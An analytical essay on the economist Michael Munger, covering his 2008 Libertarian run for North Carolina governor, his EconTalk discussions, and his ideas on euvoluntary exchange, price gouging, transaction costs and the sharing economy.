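The candidates differed most clearly on schools. North Carolina allowed only 100 charter schools, which are publicly funded but run outside the ordinary school system, and Munger wanted to raise the cap. He also proposed giving low-income pupils in the 40 poorest counties $1,500 vouchers to use at public or private schools. Perdue's campaign was attacking McCrory for supporting vouchers at all. Munger answered the usual objection, that vouchers take money from public schools, by saying that most pupils would stay where they were, so most of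 the money would go to public schools.

Those schools would gain money only if few enough pupils left. Suppose a school has 500 eligible pupils, each with a $1,500 voucher, and loses $8,000 of ordinary funding for each one who leaves. If 50 leave, it receives $675,000 in vouchers from those who stay and loses $400,000. If 79 or more leave, it is worse off. The defence is therefore strongest when few families use the vouchers to change schools, which is also when the policy does least to widen their choice. With vouchers this small, few families may well have changed schools.

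His plan for roads drew most on public choice. Munger said legislators built roads where developers wanted them and received campaign contributions in return. He would have asked the legislature to hand control of road projects for three years to an expert commission, which would rank them by economic need. Legislators would then vote yes or no on the whole list, as Congress did when it closed military bases. Because they couldn't amend the list, they couldn't trade their votes for roads in their own districts.

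### Getting into the debates

WRAL, a Raleigh television station, invited only candidates with at least 10 percent in the polls to its debate on 9 September, which excluded Munger, who was polling between 4 and 6 percent. Munger (2008) replied in a press release that the station had let Robert Orr into a Republican primary debate in January when Orr was also below 10 percent. WRAL offered Munger a taped half-hour interview that might appear on its website, which he called "separate but equal", the old legal defence of segregation.

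A polling threshold is hard on candidates whom voters haven't heard of, though a station can't invite everyone to a debate. The Salisbury Post editorial *Expanding debate* (2008) called this a Catch-22 because debates leave these candidates out for having no realistic chance, and being left out ensures that they never get one. Rasmussen Reports made matters worse for Munger when it stopped including him in its surveys.

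UNC-TV, the public broadcaster, invited all three candidates to debate and said it would go ahead even if one declined. No minor-party candidate for governor or US senator in the state had received such an invitation before, according to Ballot Access News' *North Carolina Debate Break-Through* (2008). Perdue declined, so Munger debated McCrory alone on 24 September. The only debate with all three was in Charlotte on 15 October, the night before early voting began.

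Journalists generally liked Munger. In *McCrory-Munger* (2008), the columnist Jack Betts found the September debate more congenial than earlier ones and thought Munger explained his views clearly, as a teacher would. INDY Week said in its endorsements that it would have recommended a protest vote for him if Perdue and McCrory hadn't differed in substance. *The Third Man* (2008), in the libertarian magazine Reason, was friendly but noted that he had built no political machine. His party chair said the campaign's offices were two kitchen tables and a home office. Munger could also be rude, calling Perdue a "Stepford wife" and the Republican candidates "circus clowns".

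At the end of the campaign, Munger walked into the Atlantic in a jacket and loafers while his campaign manager filmed him. He meant it as a comment on news media that cover stunts instead of substance. By mid-November, about 800 people had watched the video.

### The result

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Beverly Perdue (Democrat) | 2,146,189 | 50.27% |
| Pat McCrory (Republican) | 2,001,168 | 46.88% |
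| Michael Munger (Libertarian) | 121,584 | 2.85% |

Some accounts give Munger 121,585 votes, but the official total of 4,268,941 requires the lower figure.

Perdue won by 145,021 votes, more than Munger received. If all of Munger's voters had chosen McCrory instead, McCrory would have had 2,122,752 votes and still lost by 23,437.

Before the election, the pollster Tom Jensen told WFAE, a Charlotte radio station, that Munger was hurting Perdue, because 60 percent of Munger's supporters planned to vote for Barack Obama. The worry was reasonable, since Munger was at 4 percent and Perdue and McCrory were a point apart. But if 60 percent of Munger's voters had gone to Perdue and the rest to McCrory, her winning margin would have grown by about 24,000 votes.

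The Libertarian Party needed 2 percent of the vote, or about 85,400 votes, to stay on the ballot. Under the old 10 percent rule, it would have needed almost 427,000. Munger passed the 2 percent threshold by some 36,000 votes, so the party could run candidates in 2010 and 2012 without another petition. It was the first time the party had stayed on the ballot through votes.

Few of Munger's votes seem to have been for him personally, since Chris Cole, the Libertarian candidate for the US Senate, got 133,430 votes on the same day. Munger won more votes than any earlier Libertarian candidate for governor, but Scott McLaughlin had won a larger share, 4.1 percent, in 1992.

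### What he learned, and the wasted vote

Munger (2010) described the campaign in *I have a real meeting at 10:30*, a chapter in a collection of memoirs by political scientists who had worked in politics. In *Ten Lessons to Look for in Campaign Chronicles*, the editors, Bowers and Daniels (2011), drew from his chapter the lesson that rules matter and aren't necessarily fair, since members of the two major parties write them. His account also shows how a small party's problems reinforce one another. Donors wouldn't back someone who probably couldn't win, and without money he couldn't become better known. In the end the campaign had to concentrate on keeping the party on the ballot.

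Munger could have predicted the shortage of money from his own work with Denzau, since a candidate with no chance of office has nothing to offer an interest group. But he told Duke Today that he was surprised by how much organisation mattered. He credited Obama's victory more to getting supporters to the polls than to charisma.

Munger argued that people shouldn't waste their one vote on "the lesser of two evils" when they could use it to show dissatisfaction with both. He was answering the usual argument that a third-party vote is wasted, so someone who prefers Munger but would much rather have Perdue than McCrory should vote for Perdue.

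If a wasted vote is one that doesn't change the winner, then every vote in this election was wasted, including each of Perdue's. The argument about wasted votes is stronger when applied to groups. In Florida in 2000, George W. Bush beat Al Gore by 537 votes while Ralph Nader, the Green candidate, received more than 97,000, so a fraction of Nader's supporters could have changed the result. Munger's supporters couldn't have changed the result in North Carolina, but the polls were so close that they couldn't have known that in advance. Their votes also counted toward the 2 percent rule, regardless of who became governor.

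Munger also said he might have won if everyone who liked him but feared wasting a vote had voted for him. They would have had to coordinate, since each needed to believe that the others would switch too, and the polls gave them no reason to believe that. Public Policy Polling had Munger at 4 percent in mid-October and 2 percent on the final weekend. He had told Reason that Libertarians usually suffer this kind of late slide.

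His last argument was that third parties change policy even when they lose, by raising ideas that the winners take up. In the Duke Chronicle's *Munger continues efforts despite electoral loss* (2008), he said Perdue had already adopted some of his ideas on transportation. In the same interview, he called the election "business as usual" and predicted that nothing would change. The party has grown from the 13,000 registered members Munger counted in 2006 to 46,755 in November 2026, but it holds no seats in the state legislature.

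### Later races

Munger has since run for the legislature three times, with these results from Ballotpedia:

| Year | Office | Votes | Share | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | State House, District 34 | 2,395 | 4.3% | Grier Martin (Democrat) |
| 2022 | State Senate, District 13 | 2,769 | 3.4% | Lisa Grafstein (Democrat) |
| 2024 | State House, District 40 | 1,612 | 3.0% | Joe John (Democrat) |

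In each race, the winner's margin was several times Munger's vote total. He raised $3,671 for the first race and $140 for the last. In 2020 he campaigned to dismantle the state's system of alcohol regulation, give the poorest families more school choice, and make it easier to see how the legislature assigns bills to committees, a subject close to that of his dissertation.

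## Exchange and transaction costs in his books and on EconTalk

Munger has been explaining economics on EconTalk for twenty years. Russ Roberts started the podcast in March 2006. That April, in the Cafe Hayek post *Scalping and Gifts*, he announced an episode with Munger on gifts and ticket scalping (reselling tickets at a profit). Munger was also the guest on the 500th episode, his 29th appearance, and on the 750th in August 2020.

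In January 2025 they discussed whether Elon Musk could shrink the federal government through the new Department of Government Efficiency. That July they discussed what capitalism is, and Munger distinguished it from voluntary exchange and from markets. His 51st appearance aired on 16 March 2026, the podcast's twentieth anniversary, and his 52nd, about public choice, aired on 28 September. According to EconTalk's episode list, he had not appeared again by the end of November.

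The September episode included the "Munger Test", in which people who want to give the government a new power replace the word "government" with the name of the politician they trust least. Munger's 2014 version used politicians the reader knew. The new one is harsher, and hardly any power would pass it. Even some powers that most people want a government to have would fail.

### Paying for basketball tickets with time

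In his papers Munger sets out a definition and defends it, while on EconTalk Roberts interrupts him with awkward cases and Munger sometimes makes concessions. The March 2026 episode was about tickets for the Duke-UNC basketball game at Duke's small arena (Hoover Institution, 2026, transcript).

Duke's arena holds about 9,000 people, and even poor seats cost $1,100 on a resale site. Duke still gives about 1,200 places to students free, and it checks identity cards so that students can't sell their places. It has some 6,000 undergraduates, so many who want a seat won't get one. Munger listed four ways to decide who gets something scarce: raise the price, make people queue, hold a lottery or let someone in authority choose. UNC uses a lottery, while Duke's students queue in tents for about six weeks.

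Munger argued that a queue is a price too. He quoted Adam Smith's remark that the real price of everything is "the toil and trouble of acquiring it". Someone who waits in line 20 minutes for a $7 latte gives up the time as well as the money.

Roberts added a puzzle he used to give his students. A professor promises the exam answers to the first five people outside the office door at midnight, and later, out of kindness, provides five luxurious chairs. Five people still line up, but they arrive much earlier. Something similar happened at Duke after 1986, when a group of students rented a party tent to wait in and the university let it stay up.

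A hypothetical example shows why making the wait more comfortable doesn't help. Suppose a ticket is worth $1,000 to the least eager student who gets one, and each hour in the January cold costs that student $20 in misery and lost time. The student will wait up to 50 hours. If a tent halves the hourly cost to $10, competition raises the wait to 100 hours. Either way, the student gives up $1,000 worth of comfort and time, which nobody else receives. Under an auction, Duke would receive the $1,000, and under a lottery the winners would keep most of the ticket's value, which is why Munger said a lottery looked more efficient.

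The students run the queue themselves under a 50-page constitution, with appeals and unpaid "line monitors". When the monitors sound an air horn in the middle of the night, a third of each tent's members must check in within five minutes or lose their place. When too many groups register, they all sit an exam on the season's basketball trivia. Roberts objected that an exam would pick studious people instead of loud ones. Munger first called it a test of loyalty, like making Chinese officials memorise classical poetry. He then made the weaker claim that it measured devotion better than anything else that was easy to measure.

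He also defended the whole system, though it costs Duke millions of dollars. He said that hardship creates lasting bonds, as in elite military units, and that students who camp out later give more to the university. He conceded that part of this is selection. People willing to sleep outside for Duke basketball would probably be generous to Duke anyway, so the comparison doesn't show how much camping itself increases giving.

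### What makes an exchange euvoluntary

A student who finds the tent unbearable can go home and watch the game on television, but many buyers and sellers have no tolerable alternative to making a deal. Munger coined the word "euvoluntary", from a Greek prefix meaning good or true, to mark this difference. An exchange is euvoluntary only if, among other conditions, neither side is forced into it by the lack of a tolerable alternative. He discussed the idea with Roberts in an EconTalk episode of 20 June 2011, which Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2015) cites.

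The main statement is a paper in *Social Philosophy and Policy*, *Euvoluntary or Not, Exchange is Just*, by Munger (2011). He had posted its definition on his blog in Mungowitz End's *Does It Matter if Exchange is "Euvoluntary"?* (2010). It has five conditions, which a shopper buying a 90-cent bottle of water easily meets:

1. **Ownership.** The shop owns the water and the shopper owns the money.
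2. **Capacity to transfer.** Each can hand over what they own. Someone might own a thing and still have no legal power to sell it.
3. **No regret.** Each side gets at least the value it expected, so the water isn't poisonous.
4. **No threats.** Neither side says "trade or I'll shoot".
5. **No serious harm from failing to trade.** The shopper can go to another shop or drink from the tap.

The 2011 paper discussed harm to outsiders, such as pollution, in a note. Munger later made the absence of large uncompensated costs to third parties a separate condition, bringing the total to six.

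Most of the argument is about the last item on the list. Munger imagined himself dying of thirst in a desert when a taco truck appears, selling water at $1,000 a bottle or three for $2,500. He can refuse, and the driver hasn't threatened him, so the sale is voluntary in the ordinary sense. But it isn't euvoluntary, because without a deal he would die, while the driver would only earn a little less that day. Munger measured economic power by this gap between the two sides' alternatives to a deal.

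According to the paper, the state should permit all euvoluntary exchanges, and inequality that results only from them gives no reason to redistribute wealth. The paper also argues that the state should generally permit exchanges that are not euvoluntary, because trading may be the only way for desperate people to improve their position.

### Ice after a hurricane

Price gouging is a good test of the second claim. North Carolina law at the time forbade sellers in a disaster area to charge prices for necessities that were "unreasonably excessive under the circumstances". The paper's example came from Munger's 2007 essay about Raleigh after Hurricane Fran in 1996, when police stopped men from selling ice at high prices and the people waiting to buy it applauded.

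Suppose, with made-up figures, that a bag of ice normally costs $2. After the storm knocks out the power, bringing in a bag from an undamaged town costs $6 in fuel, labour and risk, and a seller asks $10. A diabetic who must keep insulin cold would pay $50 and a neighbour who wants cold beer would pay $5, so only the diabetic buys. If the law caps the price at $3, nobody brings in ice. The neighbour is no worse off, but the diabetic may lose the insulin, so the cap does the most harm to the person with the worst alternative.

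Critics call such sales exploitation. The philosopher Michael Sandel gave the example of a peasant who agrees to sell a kidney or cornea to feed a starving family, and argued that necessity coerces the peasant as surely as a threat would. Munger accepted that the sale isn't truly voluntary. But in AIER's *What limits should be placed on the ability of individuals to enter*, he asked whether the peasant would thank someone who sent soldiers to prevent it, since the family would still be starving. He called his principle that helping people mustn't leave them worse off than they were "non-worseness."

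The reply works against a ban, but the price could be capped instead. A cap of $7 would still cover the seller's costs and would save the diabetic $3. Munger answers this in *Euvoluntariness and just market exchange* (2013), an article with the Chilean scholar Ricardo Guzmán on an obscure note by the philosopher John Locke. In Locke's case, a merchant sells corn for 5 shillings a bushel at Ostend and 20 at Dunkirk, twenty miles away, where there is almost a famine. Only merchants know their costs and risks, so officials would have to guess at a cap, and if they guess too low, the ships will stop coming.

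That is a strong reason to be cautious about caps, but it is weaker where costs are easy to check, and it doesn't help a diabetic who has only $4. In a passage that National Review quoted, Munger argued that objections to exchange are really objections to "imbalances in the distribution of power and wealth". On that view, the remedy for the diabetic is money or free ice, which would preserve the seller's reason to drive in.

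In their article, Guzmán and Munger also gave up part of the claim in the 2011 paper's title. In another of Locke's cases, a horse's owner values it at £40, and a desperate stranger with no time to reach the market would pay £70. Locke held that the just price is £40, since anything above it exploits the stranger's need. Guzmán and Munger concluded that every exchange in a competitive market is just, even when it isn't euvoluntary, but that some exchanges between a single buyer and a single seller are unjust. By 2019 they were writing of "unconscionable bargaining power", the ability to extort an inordinate share of the gains from someone in dire need.

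So the number of trucks matters. If ten sellers compete, they will probably push the price down from $10 towards the $6 it costs to bring the ice in. If only one truck reaches a town that the flood has cut off, its driver is in the position of the man with the horse, and charging $50 would be wrong. Even then, the state should not necessarily forbid the sale, because buying ice at an unjust price may be better than having none.

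The history of marine salvage suggests that agreeing on emergency prices in advance could solve the problem. The whaling ship *Richmond* ran onto rocks with a valuable cargo of oil, and other captains agreed to rescue it on terms that gave them most of the oil's value. In *Post v. Jones* (1856), the US Supreme Court refused to uphold the bargain because the stranded captain had no other offers. Munger pointed out that captains who expect only a small salvage fee may prudently sail past. Insurers solved this by guaranteeing a high rescue price in advance, which captains accepted without knowing whether they would be rescuers or rescued. A city could similarly agree on prices with ice suppliers before the hurricane season.

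### *Tomorrow 3.0* and the power drill

Most trades that don't happen are perfectly legal. They don't happen because arranging them costs more than they are worth, as with the empty driveway near the stadium. In *Tomorrow 3.0* (2018), Munger divided these transaction costs into three parts:

- **Triangulation** is finding someone to trade with. An Airbnb guest needs to know who has a spare room in the right town.
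- **Transfer** is getting the thing, and the payment for it, from one side to the other. The guest needs the keys and the wifi password.
- **Trust** is being sure of getting what was promised. The guest worries about the room, and the owner about the guest.

Munger wrote, "If you want to know why at present we own rather than share ..." The last phrase is now the title of his podcast, which began on 9 May 2023, according to My Podcast Data's *The Answer Is Transaction Costs*. It runs short weekly episodes in the summer and a monthly interview for the rest of the year. *The Answer Is Transaction Costs* lists an interview in which Anja Shortland explained how ransomware gangs and their victims overcome the problem of trust to trade when no court will enforce the deal.

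Entrepreneurs have always made and sold goods, but software now lets them sell reductions in transaction costs instead. A phone can find the nearest spare car, take the payment and show earlier passengers' ratings of the driver. Once the program exists, each further trade costs very little to arrange. Uber could therefore grow without making cars. Munger compared the change to the adoption of agriculture and to the Industrial Revolution.

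Whether a household is better off owning or renting a power drill depends on the costs of each. In an illustrative example, a household can buy a drill for $100 and will use it ten times before it wears out or goes missing. Renting one involves a $3 fee each time, plus the trouble of arranging it.

| Cost per use | Through a newspaper advertisement | Through an app |
|---|---|---|
| Rental fee | $3 | $3 |
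| Triangulation | $8 | $1 |
| Transfer | $10 | $3 |
| Trust | $4 | $1 |
| Total | $25 | $8 |
| **Ten uses** | **$250** | **$80** |

With the newspaper, the household buys the drill because $100 is less than $250. With the app, it rents and saves $20, although the drill and the fee haven't changed. A carpenter who uses a drill every day would still own one, because the $3 fees alone would soon exceed the purchase price.

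There would also be fewer drills. Fifty such households now own fifty drills, which cost $5,000 in all, and use them a total of 500 times. One $300 professional drill that lasts for 500 uses could replace them. Munger therefore expected the number of goods in circulation to "plummet" and the goods to become much better made.

A difficulty with this reasoning is that people often want to use the same thing at the same time. If all fifty households want to drill on Saturday morning, one drill won't be enough. A car may stand idle for 23 hours a day, but many people need one during the same hour, so the idle hours exaggerate how many cars a city could do without. The problem is worse for clothes and kitchens, since most people want to be dressed during the day and eat at about the same times.

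Arnold Kling, an economist who reviewed the book for Econlib in 2018, admired it as an introduction to economics but asked whether it described a new road to serfdom. If corporations owned most homes and cars, citizens might care less about defending liberty, and others could deny them shelter or transport. The economist Tyler Cowen had voiced unease about declining ownership in a Bloomberg column that August. Kling was optimistic in the end, because people have depended more and more on strangers since the first cities and have developed rules and institutions to cope.

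Kling's optimism depends on there being many companies to rent from. A tenant who can choose among twenty landlords is like the shopper with the 90-cent water. If one platform controls the only available flats, the tenant's alternative is homelessness, and a lease may no longer be euvoluntary. Owning a home protects against that, a benefit the drill calculation omits.

Munger returned to the subject in *The Sharing Economy* (2021), a shorter book for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London. Its subtitle, *Its Pitfalls and Promises*, is much more guarded than his talk of revolution in 2018.

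### Ownership, jobs and a basic income

In *Tomorrow 3.0*, Munger predicted that by the end of the century the idea of ownership would "seem quaint and archaic". He added that very few people under thirty would have driver's licences or jobs.

Housing, the largest thing most households own, shows little sign of the first change. The Census Bureau put American homeownership at about 64 percent in 2018 and about 65 percent in 2025. Seven years is too short to refute a forecast for 2100, but homeownership has not yet changed on the scale of the agricultural revolution.

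The evidence on work is more mixed. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, estimated that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the White House Council of Economic Advisers did with 35 when he ran it. He worried about what this means for people who learn by doing junior work, and saw difficult problems "at least in certain pockets of the labor market". His estimate is an experienced manager's judgement about one small office, and problems in some pockets are far less severe than a world in which hardly anyone under thirty works. Furman was also writing about AI, not sharing, so job losses of this kind would support Munger's prediction more than his account of the cause.

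Munger expected jobs to disappear, so near the end of the book he argued for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. The proposal fits reasonably well with his work on exchange, though it may surprise readers who know him as a Libertarian candidate. A guaranteed income makes it easier for people to refuse bad offers, while a ban on those offers only takes away an option.

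Expense is the obvious obstacle. Paying $1,000 a month to 260 million American adults would cost about $3.1 trillion a year, before any savings from programmes the payments replaced. Money also would not replace everything a job provides. Munger wrote that people need an identity, and a community built around it, more than they need jobs as such, and that they would have to find new identities and communities. It is hard to see how a government could supply these.

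### What he has said about artificial intelligence

Munger's clearest statement about AI is in *The Socialist Generation Debate*, an article in The Daily Economy that Capitalism Magazine reprinted on 2 June 2023 as *Ludwig Von Mises, F.A. Hayek and the Price Generation, Not Calculation, Debate*. It takes up the old question of whether planners could run an economy without markets. The economist Daron Acemoglu had recently asked whether greater computing power changes the answer. Munger said neither faster computers nor artificial intelligence could solve the problem. He imagined planners with an infinitely fast computer and a perfect list of every resource, then asked whether they should make a widget with ten pounds of iron or an ounce of gold. The answer depends on what people would have to give up in each case. In his view, that information doesn't exist until people trade, so the computer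 would lack the data it needs.

More capable AI doesn't affect this argument, since Munger had already assumed unlimited computing power. The doubtful step is leaving people's wants off the list of what the planner knows. A planner who knew what everyone would choose in every situation could work out the trade-off, so Munger also needs to claim that people form their valuations partly by choosing among real prices. That is plausible for a new product nobody has tried, but less plausible for a familiar one such as bread.

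In the basketball episode, which he recorded on 4 January 2026, Munger also described asking an AI which college team had the biggest home-court advantage. It answered Duke. When he pressed it on betting lines and on scores at home and away, it said Duke wasn't in the top ten on either measure. He asked what its first answer was based on, and it replied that everyone says so. Munger concluded that Duke's reputation is worth money in television contracts even if there is no evidence for it.
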